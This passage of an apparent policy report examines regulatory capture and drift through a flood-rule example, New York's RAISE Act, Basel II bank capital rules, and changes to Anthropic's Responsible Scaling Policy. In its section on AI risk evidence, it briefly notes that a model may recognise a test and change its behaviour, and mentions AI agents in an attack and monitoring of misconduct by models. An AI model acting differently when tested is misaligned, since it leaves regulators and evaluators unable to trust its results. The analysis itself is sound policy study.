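Carpenter and Moss also separate weak capture from strong capture. Capture is weak if the public is still better off with the regulation than without it, and strong if the public would be better off abolishing it or starting again. The conclusion to their book expresses this as a formula, where *B* is the benefit of a regulation, *K* is its cost and *C* is now the benefit lost to capture. If a regulation is worth having whenever its net benefit is above zero, capture is strong when *B* − *K* − *C* is negative.

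Suppose the valley's flood rule would prevent 10 million in damage over a century and cost 4 million in stone and labour, a net gain of 6 million. If the builders' influence reduces the damage prevented by 2 million, the rule still leaves the valley 4 million better off. If their influence reduces it by 7 million, the owners pay 4 million for walls that prevent only 3 million in damage, and the valley should scrap or replace the rule.

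Stigler's followers often recommended abolishing captured regulation, which makes sense only if the capture is strong. Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is rare. Where capture is corrosive, they favour replacing the regulation, since abolishing it would complete what the industry had started. Their example is the Minerals Management Service, the American offshore drilling agency, which the government broke up and replaced after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010. In the same book, Christopher Carrigan finds that voters and elected legislators had also pushed the agency in the industry's favour, by giving it aims that may have been incompatible, although many people regard it as a textbook case of capture.

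The distinction is useful because it lets an investigator say that an industry weakened a rule without claiming that the rule is worthless. But it depends heavily on comparing the rule with no regulation at all, which is a low standard, so a rule on a catastrophic risk could lose most of its value to lobbying and still count as only weakly captured.

### What researchers have found about AI companies

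Research on the AI industry has so far mostly described how capture might happen. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei et al., 2024) reports interviews with 17 experts on American AI policy about how companies influence it. Agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems officials take up, came up in 15 of the interviews. Thirteen experts named advocacy, which includes lobbying, and ten named academic capture, in which companies gain influence over the researchers officials rely on. These counts indicate which channels the experts worry about, but don't measure how often companies use them or whether they change any law.

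In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) tried to catalogue the methods more fully. They listed 27 mechanisms, including lobbying, private meetings, political contributions and the "revolving door", in which people move between government and the companies it regulates. They then found 249 instances of these mechanisms in 100 news articles.

The study states that it does not measure how much capture occurs, so its total of 249 is not a count of capture cases. Several of the 27 mechanisms are things companies do whether or not any official gives in, such as exaggerating what a technology can do or complaining of unfair rules. One of the most common groups consists of breaking existing laws on privacy, copyright and competition, or interpreting them in self-serving ways. That is evasion as this report uses the term, and it can happen even when the regulator has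 not been captured.

The choice of articles also affected the results. Twenty-five came from a collection the researchers had compiled while discussing capture, and the other 75 were Reuters reports from the months around three international AI summits. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the first group and 3 per cent of the second. Applying the categories also takes a lot of judgement. Two people read each article separately and at first marked exactly the same mechanisms in only 21 of the 100, with none in common in 35. They reasonably settled the differences by discussion, but another pair might have settled them differently.

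Birhane and colleagues call the situation an emergency, but their catalogue is better suited to helping investigators decide where to look. Finding out whether companies captured a particular law requires following that law from draft to signature.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025 to make developers of the most powerful AI models publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The act is a useful case to study because it changed a great deal in public.

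In December, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the bill's text with a nearly word-for-word copy of SB 53, a law California had adopted that year, according to people who had seen the document and were cited in Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). She reportedly threatened to veto the bill otherwise, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The bill's sponsors, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly member Alex Bores, bargained to keep some of the original provisions. Hochul signed the original text on 19 December on condition that the legislature amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, as Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains.

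City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) describes the main changes:

| | Legislature's bill | Governor's proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing unsafe models | Banned | No ban | No ban |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| What a company must report | Incidents, and threats it believes to be imminent | Only incidents that have definitely happened | Incidents, including those it reasonably believes have happened |
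| How the law picks out the main companies | Cost of computation | Revenue | Revenue |

The sponsors also won stricter wording for the safety plans and a new state office to oversee the law. One change even widened the law's reach. The version signed in December covered harm to 100 people or more (Mondaq, *New York's RAISE Act*), and the final one covers risks to more than 50 (Mondaq, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Both also cover damage on the scale of a billion dollars.

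The governor's and sponsors' requests are fairly clear, but the companies' role is much less so. Axios reported that AI companies and startups had urged major changes and suggested something closer to the California law. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reports that lobbyists negotiated changes in that direction, arguing that companies needed the same rules in every state. In the week that Hochul sent back her proposal, a political committee called Leading the Future began advertising against Bores, who was running for Congress. New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), from Gounardes's office, describes "millions in lobbying by Big Tech firms", but a sponsor has reason to play up the opposition he overcame. None of these accounts names a company that asked for a particular change.

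The standard first requires a statement of the public interest. Carpenter and Moss mention the repeated decisions of elected representatives as a possible measure, so one candidate is the bill as the legislature first passed it. But the same legislature later passed the amendments, though it faced losing the whole bill otherwise. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that Hochul gave a different account of the public interest, a "unified benchmark" with California. People can reasonably disagree about which is right. The public's loss will seem large to someone who believes that a ban on unsafe models would prevent disasters, and smaller to someone who doubts that a developer or a court could recognise an unreasonable risk in advance.

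The text shifted towards what the companies wanted, then moved part of the way back. The companies didn't all gain equally. A threshold based on revenue spares many Chinese developers, as well as startups that raise billions from investors but sell very little. It didn't directly help the largest American companies, which are covered either way. Removing the ban helped every developer that might one day have wanted to release a model the state considered unsafe.

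The weakest part of the charge is the claim that the companies caused the governor's proposal. They certainly acted, and they wanted roughly what she proposed, but she had other reasons to propose it. California already had a law she could copy, and President Trump was preparing an executive order against state regulation of AI, which may have made it attractive for the two states to stand together. She also regularly amends bills when she signs them, and has done so with roughly one in seven of the bills she receives, according to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* (2025).

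A lobbyist's phrases in an official draft can sometimes reveal who wrote it, but Hochul took her text from California's public statute, so its wording doesn't show whether companies influenced her. City & State reports that California's law had changed significantly at the request of AI developers. If so, the companies may have had their main effect in California, and New York could have adopted those changes without any meetings in Albany. Letters or meeting records showing what Hochul's office wanted before the companies approached it would help to establish whether they also influenced her directly.

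Capture of the RAISE Act is plausible but so far unproven. If it did happen, it was probably weak capture, because New York had no such law before and developers must now publish plans and report incidents. It would also have been capture of rule-making. A developer could comply fully with the final law and still release a dangerous model if its own published plan allowed it, so strict enforcement would not restore the protection that the ban was supposed to give.

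A single law can't settle the question, because Carpenter and Moss define capture as happening "consistently or repeatedly". Another decision by the same governor is ambiguous evidence of repetition. In November 2026 Hochul vetoed a bill that would have made AI services warn users that answers might be wrong. The legislature had passed it almost unanimously. Campbell (2026), in *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*, reports that trade groups for companies including OpenAI and Meta had lobbied against it and warned that it might be unconstitutional. Hochul gave much the same reason, that it could violate the right to free speech by covering art and fiction. She may have been doing the companies a favour, or they may have had a good legal argument, which lawyers can assess regardless of who made it first.

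A fair test of capture would also have to count the decisions that went against the industry. In July 2026 Hochul stopped the construction of large data centres for a year, and in September she said the state might look into requiring a "kill switch" for AI systems (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*).

Enforcement of the RAISE Act is due to begin in January 2027, so it is too early to say whether anyone will capture it. The new office's first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, used to be head of compliance at Theta Lake, an AI security company. His hiring gives little reason to suspect a revolving door, because Theta Lake is not one of the large developers that the office will oversee, and the state needed somebody who understood the technology and the law. A move from the office to one of those developers soon after a lenient decision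 would be a better reason for suspicion, although by Carpenter and Moss's standard it still wouldn't be proof.

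## Misjudgement that the regulated industry helped to cause

Officials who have never taken a favour from an industry can still write rules that suit it, because they believe what the industry has told them. Stonehythe's council wrote such a rule when it took its three-metre figure from builders' records that left out the two worst winters.

In *information capture*, designers misjudge a risk because the targets control or select what the designers know about it. In *cultural capture*, designers or enforcers come to see the world as the targets do, without any bribe or pressure. Both differ from bribery because the officials sincerely think they are serving the public, so an investigator who looks for payments will find none. They also differ from honest error because the industry helped cause the mistaken belief. For example, Stonehythe's council would probably have judged the risk correctly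 if somebody outside the industry had kept the records, whereas Lowbank's engineers would have misjudged the river even if the town had had no builders.

### Too little information or too much

Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, uses the term more narrowly, for gaining control of a rule through excessive information. An American agency that is writing a rule must consider everything people send it, and the law doesn't limit how much they send. Appeal courts, by contrast, limit the pages, margins and even font size of a brief. A company with enough lawyers and engineers can keep sending data and objections for as long as the agency works on the rule. Groups that represent the public run out of money to read it all and drop out. The agency's file then comes mostly from one side, which is also the side likely to sue. Wagner argues that this can tilt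 a rule even when officials are determined to resist, and even when nobody planned it.

Stonehythe's builders could have caused the same misjudgement with complete and honest records. Suppose they deliver forty crates of river readings, all correct, with the two worst winters in the thirty-first crate, and the town's only clerk has a month to read them. The council may well arrive at three metres again.

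Companies can sway an official with either selective or excessive information because she can't check what she receives. *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014) quotes the legal scholar Nicholas Bagley, who writes that an agency acting in good faith may depend on companies for information and "lack the means or ability to review that information skeptically". This can happen without any plan, so some cases of information capture would not meet Carpenter and Moss's standard of proof for capture, which requires intent.

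### Regulators who identify with bankers

Kwak, a law professor, tried to explain why American financial regulators had spent two decades giving banks much of what they wanted. He found it hard to show that the regulators had betrayed the public, because many of their decisions had a plausible justification at the time. For example, one agency helped banks escape state limits on credit card late fees, which was good for the banks but might also have made credit cheaper.

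He suggests that regulators are more likely to adopt a position if it comes from people they see as belonging to their own group, people of higher status, or people they know socially. He cites experiments in which group membership and status affected behaviour for no good reason. Swiss army officers in training trusted members of their own platoon more than others, although they had been randomly assigned to platoons. In another experiment, researchers named some players "stars", supposedly for doing well in a trivia quiz but in fact more or less at random, and other players then offered the stars more money.

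Banks have advantages of this kind. Between 2009 and the middle of 2010, 148 former employees of financial regulators registered as lobbyists, so regulators often heard a bank's case from someone they might have worked with, and they might later become lobbyists themselves. Few people joined a banking agency to protect consumers, and until 2010 no federal agency had that as its main job. When staff from the team setting up the new consumer agency visited a large financial company, a company executive introduced himself to someone he took for one of the visitors. The person said, "No, I'm one of you," but worked for the company's regulator.

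A bank that changes a regulator's mind with good evidence hasn't captured the regulator. To allege cultural capture is to claim that the regulator would have rejected the same argument from someone outside their circle, which is very hard to observe. In *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016), Kwak concedes that he can't isolate the effect, because any regulatory decision has more than enough possible causes. The experiments also involved small stakes, and they don't show how far such feelings sway an official who spends months on a rule. Kwak still thinks the problem shouldn't be ignored, since a government that guards only against self-interest leaves its officials open to every other kind of influence. That is a reason to take precautions, but it doesn't show that capture caused any particular decision.

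### How Basel II set a bank's capital

Basel II, the international accord on bank capital, is a better-documented case, with evidence of misjudgement, evasion and capture. A bank's capital is, roughly, the money that belongs to its owners rather than to depositors and other lenders. Losses come out of capital first, and a bank that loses more than its capital can't repay everyone.

The accord's full text is the Basel Committee's *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (2006). The committee consisted of central banks and supervisors from thirteen countries. It required banks to hold capital of at least 8 per cent of their *risk-weighted assets*, which meant multiplying each loan by a percentage that was supposed to reflect its risk:

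required capital = 8% × risk weight × amount lent

A bank that lends 100 million at a weight of 100 per cent therefore needs 8 million in capital. At a weight of 50 per cent it needs only 4 million. If it loses 5 million on those loans, it survives with 8 million in capital but fails with 4 million, so whoever chooses the weight can affect whether the bank survives.

Under the first Basel accord, of 1988, regulators sorted assets into a few broad groups and gave each group a fixed risk weight, which determined how much capital a bank had to hold. A bank could therefore earn more by lending to the riskiest borrowers in a group without holding any more capital. Basel II was meant to end this by tying capital more closely to the risk of each loan. Banks could use a standard approach with mostly fixed weights, or use their own models to estimate the chance that each borrower would default within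 a year. A formula turned that estimate into a weight. In the most advanced version, banks also estimated how much they would lose if the borrower defaulted.

There was a reasonable case for this, because a bank knows more about its borrowers than a supervisor does. But banks also gained whenever the estimates fell. The committee knew of the danger and set detailed requirements that a bank's models had to meet before supervisors could approve them.

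### Which banks were using it when the crisis began

The financial crisis began in the summer of 2007, when Basel II was barely in force. The Basel Committee had made the accord available from the end of 2006 and its most advanced methods from the end of 2007. European banks could stay under the 1988 accord during 2007, and many did. American regulators adopted their version of Basel II only in December 2007, with long trial periods, so the big American commercial banks also entered the crisis under the 1988 accord. Basel II can't simply have caused the failing banks' losses, because most of those banks had not yet adopted it.

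The idea behind Basel II, that banks could use their own models to calculate capital, was already in use in part of the system. In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission let the largest investment banks, such as Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers, do this. In return it got new powers to oversee them, but according to Kwak it hardly used them. Regulators had also accepted banks' own models for assets held for trading since the late 1990s, under a 1996 amendment to the first Basel accord. Critics of the idea therefore have a better case than critics of Basel II.

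Northern Rock, a British mortgage lender, did use Basel II. In June 2007 its regulator approved its models, and weeks later the bank announced a higher dividend because it expected to need less capital. In September its customers queued in the street to withdraw their money. Northern Rock had funded long-term mortgages with short-term borrowing, and its lenders had stopped lending. Basel II set no minimum for cash or assets that a bank could sell quickly, so obeying it did not protect the bank against losing that funding.

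### Risks to the whole system

Northern Rock's collapse points to misjudgement, as does the *Turner Review* (2009), a report on the crisis by Adair Turner, chair of the British financial regulator. Turner argued that regulators had concentrated on the soundness of individual banks and paid too little attention to the system as a whole. Suppose ten banks hold the same kind of mortgage investment, and each has enough capital for an ordinary fall in its price. If one has to sell, the price drops and the other nine record losses. Some of those then sell too, and the price drops further. One bank's model, fitted to calm years, won't predict this, because the other banks weren't selling at the same time in those years.

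Daniel Tarullo, a law professor who later joined the board of the US Federal Reserve, criticised the Basel II accord in *Banking on Basel* (2008). He doubted that supervisors could properly monitor such complex models. People cite his book in support of both readings of the accord because it also discusses how banks exploited the capital rules.

The designers knew about some of these gaps. They made the capital required for a loan depend on the borrower and not on the bank's other loans, because accounting for those would have been too complex for most banks and supervisors. The accord's introduction warned that major losses might be more likely than its formulas allowed for. The accord also let countries add a simpler limit on borrowing, partly in case the measures of risk were wrong. The committee arguably accepted the risk knowingly, but a general warning does not show that it made an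 informed decision to accept a crisis on the scale of 2008, which it would certainly have rejected.

### How German banks estimated their own risks

The best evidence of evasion comes from Germany. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, used the central bank's register of large loans to check whether banks' estimates had been accurate. Of the 1,603 banks in their data, 45 had applied to use their own models, and those 45 made about half of the loans.

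The banks moved to the new approach gradually, one group of loans at a time, as supervisors approved the models. For several years, a bank had to estimate the chance of default both for loans that had moved and for loans that hadn't, but the estimate affected its capital only where a model was already approved. Behn and colleagues could therefore compare two banks' estimates for the same company in the same year, when only one bank's estimate affected its capital. Both banks were estimating the same thing, so honest estimates should have agreed on average.

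Where the estimate counted towards required capital, it was 22 to 29 per cent lower, which cut the requirement by roughly 12.5 to 17.5 per cent. Behn and colleagues also compared the estimates with actual default rates. By their rough calculation, banks would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for these loans, or 76 per cent more, if the rules had used the actual rates. In the example above, the bank with 4 million in capital would have needed about 7 million.

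A downturn can make an honest forecast look too low, but in this case the same banks showed no such bias on the loans where the estimate didn't matter. The gap also followed the banks' incentives:

- It was largest for the safest borrowers, for whom a small cut in the estimate saved the most capital.
- Banks that were short of capital reported lower estimates than others, even for the same company.
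- The results were much more pronounced under the advanced version, which left more of the figures to the bank.
- Banks charged higher interest on the loans with approved models, which suggests that they knew those loans were risky.

Behn and colleagues write that their study is not about outright fraud. When an existing loan moved to the new approach, its risk estimate didn't change significantly. But loans made in the year after the reform performed much worse than predicted, compared with loans made in the year before. They liken this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to influence it. For example, a loan officer who hears that a company is about to lose its main customer has less reason to record this if it will only raise the bank's capital requirement.

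"Evasion" still seems a fair word for the whole pattern, since it amounts to following only the letter of the rules. But the data on estimates begin in 2008, so they show how banks behaved under Basel II, not what started the crisis.

### The banks' part in writing the rules

Basel II might also be a case of capture, if the banks talked the committee into trusting their models. They had plenty of opportunity. The Basel Committee published proposals for comment in 1999, 2001 and 2003, and wrote that it had benefited from "frequent interactions with industry participants". It also ran three studies in which banks calculated how much capital the draft rules would require them to hold. The committee used data from studies of this kind to set a multiplier of 1.06, which was meant to keep the overall level of capital about the same. The banks therefore supplied some of the figures that determined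 how strict the rule would be.

Regulators normally consult the firms they regulate, though, and a committee that wrote such rules without asking any banks would probably have made worse mistakes. Scholars disagree about how much influence the banks had. In *From Failure to Failure* (2012), Ranjit Lall argued that large international banks had captured the process, and that this harmed smaller competitors and financial stability. In *Transnational Regulatory Capture?* (2012), Kevin Young found that the banks had good access to the regulators but often did not get what they asked for.

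The rule favoured the large banks because the committee wanted to reward banks for adopting better methods. But the intended reward was small. The German loans still under the standard approach had an average weight of 61.6 per cent, and the new formula would have given them 59 per cent. The low estimates reduced capital by far more. If the banks did capture the process, they mainly gained the right to make the estimates, and that part of the rule also had an honest justification.

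### Applying the full-compliance test

The test gives different results for Basel II depending on the harm:

| Harm | Would full compliance with Basel II have prevented it? |
|---|---|
| Northern Rock's collapse in 2007 | No, because the accord set no minimum for cash |
| Losses at large American commercial banks in 2007 and 2008 | The test doesn't apply, because these banks were not yet under the accord |
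| Too little capital at German banks from 2008 to 2012 | Partly, if compliance includes making accurate estimates |

How to interpret the German result depends on what the rule required. A bank that used an approved model and checked it every year had followed the procedure, which suggests the fault was in a rule that let banks estimate their own risks. But the accord also required "reasonably accurate" estimates, and estimates that are consistently too low where this saves the bank money don't meet that requirement. I put most weight on the second reading, that the banks didn't comply, though supervisors had approved the models and were supposed to notice when defaults diverged from predictions.

 

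The test can't show why the regulators first trusted the banks' models. Good arguments, selectively chosen figures or the presenters' prestige may have persuaded them, and the required capital would have been the same in each case.

### Who knows how dangerous an AI model is

AI regulators depend on the industry even more than bank regulators do. A bank supervisor can compare last year's estimates with this year's defaults across thousands of loans. Nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes, so an estimate that is too low could go unnoticed until the harm happens.

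AI developers supply most of what is known about the risks of their models. They write the thresholds that define a dangerous ability, run most of the tests, and publish the results in *system cards*, the reports that accompany new models. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework set two levels of dangerous capability, "High" and "Critical". A group of OpenAI staff reviewed the evidence and advised the company's leaders, who made the decision. Basel II similarly let banks use their own risk models, but only with a supervisor's approval, which OpenAI's procedure did not require.

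Outside evaluators can test a model before its release if the developer gives them access. For METR's August 2025 report on GPT-5, OpenAI let METR read the model's written reasoning and answered a list of questions about how it had trained the model. METR's conclusions relied partly on those answers, and OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve the report before METR published it. After the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, METR was able to study what the agents had written to one another, but this was an investigation of an incident rather than a test before release.

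As of late 2026, outsiders can repeat some of a developer's tests and look for abilities it missed. Without the developer's cooperation, they generally can't examine unreleased models or find out which results it left out. The EU AI Act, however, allows the European Commission to evaluate a general-purpose model itself and to demand access to do so. The Commission's powers to enforce these rules were due to begin in August 2026, so there is little experience of how it will use them.

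Even access may not be enough. Rost contrasts the most capable models with COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. COMPAS is a trade secret, but it is simple enough for a statistician to assess if the company disclosed how it worked. Rost argues that even full access to a model's parameters and training records doesn't solve the problem of a model that recognises a test and changes its behaviour. The developer of such a model may be misinformed too.

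Reed and colleagues give three reasons why a firm that uses an AI system may not know the system's risks. Its suppliers may withhold what they know, probably for commercial reasons. They may not know that they have created a risk. Or the risk may come from the way several companies' products interact, and appear only in use. Suppliers are withholding information only in the first case, but a regulator who doesn't know the risks either can't easily tell which reason applies.

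Relying on an industry's evidence can also work reasonably well. Medical device makers supply the evidence for their own products, and by early 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised more than 1,250 devices that use AI. Rost rates the agency's accountability as strong because its reviewers can assess the evidence and it can order products off the market. But most of those devices do one narrow task, and none used generative AI.

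AI regulators depend on developers, but that doesn't show that developers have misled them. To show information capture, someone would have to identify a risk that a rule underestimates and trace the error to what developers reported or left out.

### Is all misjudgement capture?

It is tempting to skip that work and assume that the industry is behind every low estimate. The reasoning would be:

1. Designers depend on the industry for information about the risk.
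2. The industry gains when they estimate the risk as low.
3. So when they estimate it too low, that is the industry's doing.

If this were right, pure misjudgement would hardly exist, and Lowbank would be a case of capture that nobody had investigated properly.

The claim that regulators depend on the industry for evidence is often false. Lowbank's engineers took their own readings. The Board of Trade had a draft from its own surveyor that would have given the *Titanic* enough lifeboats, and Japanese officials could have consulted historical documents about ancient tsunamis. Dependence is a problem where the industry produces the only evidence, as with banks' models and most tests of unreleased AI systems.

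The industry doesn't always gain from a low estimate. Stonehythe's builders did, because they worked for a fixed price, but builders who charge by the metre would gain from exaggerating the flood. A low estimate of danger may spare AI developers costly safeguards, while a high one may impress investors or support rules that burden smaller rivals. Developers don't always seem to report the lowest risk they can. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as "High" for biological and chemical risks as a precaution, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

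Low estimates of risk let banks lend more with less capital, but many banks also kept the mortgage investments that ruined them, which they probably would not have done if they had known the danger. Their managers may still have gained, because they kept at least some of the bonuses they collected in the good years. Whether "the industry" gained therefore depends on who is counted and over what period.

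When the people who design rules depend on an industry that gains from low estimates, a low estimate doesn't prove that the industry deliberately skewed it, because the industry may have made an honest mistake and passed it on. Motive and opportunity do justify an investigation, and the German study is a good example of one. Honest errors should be about the same size whether or not money depends on them, but the German banks' errors were larger when it did. In Gujarat, the auditors' false readings favoured the plants that paid them, which likewise showed that the errors weren't honest.

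Investigators of AI companies have no public comparison of this kind yet. They could compare the risk estimates a company publishes with those it uses privately to plan its own security, or have outsiders repeat a random sample of its tests. If the published figures were consistently lower, honest error would be a poor explanation. If the figures matched and both proved too low, the company was probably as mistaken as its regulator.

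The industry may also have made no estimate, as in the version of Stonehythe where the builders had never taken winter readings. They would still have gained from the low wall, but they would not have caused the error. The council could have avoided it by putting a marked post in the river and sending someone to read it in January.

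## Rules that go out of date, are weakened or are withdrawn

Suppose a council uses readings from its own post in the river to set the right height for the town's flood wall, three metres. Towns upstream then drain their marshes, so rain reaches the river faster and floods rise higher. Every owner still complies with the rule, but the wall protects the town a little less each decade, and thirty years later the town could flood.

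In 2004 the American political scientist Jacob Hacker used the term *drift* for what happens when the text of a rule stays the same while the world changes, so that the rule does less than it once did. The federal minimum wage in the United States is an example. It last rose in July 2009, to $7.25 an hour, and by the end of 2025 higher prices had cut what that sum would buy by about a third. This happened without Congress ever voting for a cut, because it failed to agree on a rise. The Senate rejected one in 2021.

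In 2005 Wolfgang Streeck and Kathleen Thelen described *conversion*, in which people put an old rule to a new use. Congress passed the Sherman Act of 1890 against business monopolies, but in 1894 Attorney General Richard Olney relied partly on it to get a court order against striking railway workers. Conversion usually leaves a record, such as this court order, because somebody has to apply the rule in the new way. Drift is harder to diagnose because it can happen without anybody doing anything.

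Under the full-compliance test, the fault for an outdated rule lies in the rule itself. Often that explanation is complete, because the designers judged the risk correctly for their own time and nobody noticed that it had changed. The *Titanic*'s lifeboat scale went out of date in this way over seventeen years, as ships grew to more than four times the tonnage at which the table stopped. An official's confidence explains most of the delay in updating it.

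But some people gain from an outdated rule. Hacker argued that opponents of American social programmes who lacked the votes to repeal them could still stop Congress from adapting them to new risks. Suppose that every spring a councillor in the river town proposes a new survey, and the builders, who work for a fixed price, get the council to postpone it. The builders break no rule and never ask for a lower wall, and the original designers made no mistake. This kind of drift lies between misjudgement and capture, and the more of the delay is due to the builders' lobbying, the closer it is to capture.

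Carpenter and Moss's standard for proving capture fits such a case badly, because it requires a shift in policy towards the industry and here the policy has not changed. An investigator would have to look for proposed updates and find out who stopped them. If nobody proposed any, an oversight is more likely than capture.

### Whether more capable AI weakens every rule

Some writers on AI governance think drift is almost inevitable in their field. They argue that governance mechanisms weaken as AI systems become more capable, and that some weaken faster than others.

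On this view, liability law holds up poorly because a court has to decide who caused a harm, which gets harder when one company builds an agent, another adapts it, and the agent chooses its own steps. Rules on computation should last longer, because chips are physical objects that officials can count. But these rules also weaken as developers learn to get the same ability from less computation, and this has already weakened the training thresholds. Testing becomes less effective because the number of things a model might do grows much faster than the number that testers can check. A company's own safety rules work until competition makes caution a serious disadvantage.

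Each of these arguments is plausible, but together they are a prediction, because nobody has measured how well the same rule worked at two levels of AI capability. The claim is that the weaknesses of these rules grow with capability, so it is not enough to list a weakness in every mechanism, since all rules have weaknesses. There are too few court cases about autonomous agents to show a trend in liability, and smuggling weakens chip controls regardless of how capable the models are.

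The evidence is better for testing. Anthropic (2026), explaining a change to its safety policy, reported that its models now pass most of the quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge. It can therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing the tests doesn't show that the risk is high. The company supported a longer laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish. In the same month Anthropic (2026) wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models could do the work of a junior AI researcher. Both statements come from a company with an interest in how people read them, but they describe what we would expect if the argument is right.

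More capable models can also help the people who enforce a rule. In February 2026 Anthropic planned to keep logs of all its critical development work and have AI search them for security threats and misconduct by staff or models. If this works, the monitoring will improve as models do. It is therefore unproven that rules generally weaken as models improve, although the tests that some rules depend on are likely to go out of date quickly.

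### Anthropic's promise to pause

A legislature may be too slow to update a rule, but a company that writes its own safety policy has a different problem, because it can change the policy whenever it likes. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has publicly changed its Responsible Scaling Policy several times, so the policy is a good case to study.

In the first version of its policy, Anthropic (2023) set out a series of AI Safety Levels. Each level matched dangerous abilities, such as substantially helping someone to make a biological weapon, with the safeguards that a model needed once it had them. If a model lacked the safeguards its abilities required, Anthropic would pause training or delay the release until they were in place. It promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming a British government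 proposal, called the commitment to pause or delay "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy.

A safety margin supported the promise. Anthropic would test a model each time its *effective compute* (training computation adjusted for better methods) grew fourfold, and it meant to set the warning line at one-sixth of the effective compute of the danger line. A model just below the warning line at one test would then reach at most about two-thirds of the danger line's effective compute by the next. After a year, Anthropic admitted that in one domain it had not designed its tests to establish this margin, because its methods could not predict abilities that precisely.

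In the first version, Anthropic also wrote that if other companies' language models posed a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". It allowed for loosening the rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state heading recklessly for a global catastrophe.

The pledge was still there in version 2.2, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025). Version 3.0, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 24 February 2026 and replaced it:

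| | Version 1.0, September 2023 | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Anthropic must do if safeguards aren't ready | Pause training or delay release | Use equally protective interim measures or, failing that, withdraw the model or delete it; pause training of equally capable models until security is ready | Delay only if it is clearly ahead, or if all its leading rivals have strong safeguards that it does not yet match |
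| What difference rivals make | None, short of an extreme emergency | Their conduct might justify lower safeguards | Their conduct decides whether Anthropic has to delay |

Version 3.0 requires delays only for "highly capable" models, which for now means models that could double the pace of AI progress. Even then, a company may stop delaying once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic moved its more demanding standards into a list of recommendations for the whole industry, and wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

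Anthropic added other duties in exchange. It must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining the dangers of its models and why it thinks the benefits justify them. Outside experts must review the report in some circumstances. A separate roadmap sets public goals for safety, which Anthropic describes as "not hard commitments". Later revisions have been smaller. In April 2026 the company clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it chooses, and then gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee it, power to approve the outside reviewers. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) followed in July.

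### Two diagnoses of the change

Anthropic's own explanation is largely that it misjudged the situation. It had expected the thresholds to be clear enough to persuade governments and competitors to act, but the tests gave ambiguous results and the American government turned towards competitiveness and growth. It also came to think that the highest safeguards might be impossible for one company. It cited a report in which the research organisation RAND judged that security against the most capable attackers is "currently not possible" and will likely need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined the higher levels so loosely that it would easily meet them, but it thought this would betray the spirit of the policy.

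Its main argument is that if one developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen" but wanted to prepare for it.

Critics think Anthropic dropped a constraint because it was about to become burdensome. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. He argued that the new policy contains soft commitments and aspirations but no hard commitments. Anthropic promises to make a good argument for safety, but he objected that the company itself decides what counts as a good argument.

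Holden Karnofsky, who worked on the new version at Anthropic, replied in advance to the charge that the company had broken a promise. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he wrote that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He granted that readers could easily have got a different impression. His claim about the warning overstates what the first version said, since its emergency clause concerned a rogue state rather than an ordinary competitor. The claim is more accurate for the versions from October 2024 onwards, which included a note mentioning rivals without equivalent safeguards.

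There is good evidence that Anthropic misjudged what was workable because it expected the science to move faster than it did. It promised a safety margin that its tests couldn't establish. It also promised to define the fourth safety level by the time it reached the third. When it activated the third level's safeguards in May 2025, it had described abilities that would call for the fourth level but had not yet specified that level's safeguards.

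These reasons explain why Anthropic rewrote the safeguards better than they explain why it gave up the pause. The pause was meant to deal with safeguards that weren't ready, and Anthropic could still have stopped training, however immature the science was. It decided that stopping while competitors continued would do more harm than good. That may be correct, but Anthropic knew about competition in 2023 and promised to pause anyway, and the new view also suits its business.

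In the same month that it activated the third level, Anthropic amended a footnote so that the level's security standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders, meaning staff with access to the systems that handle the model's parameters. The company called the revision minor, and it may have been, but it set a small precedent by making a requirement easier just when the company had to meet it.

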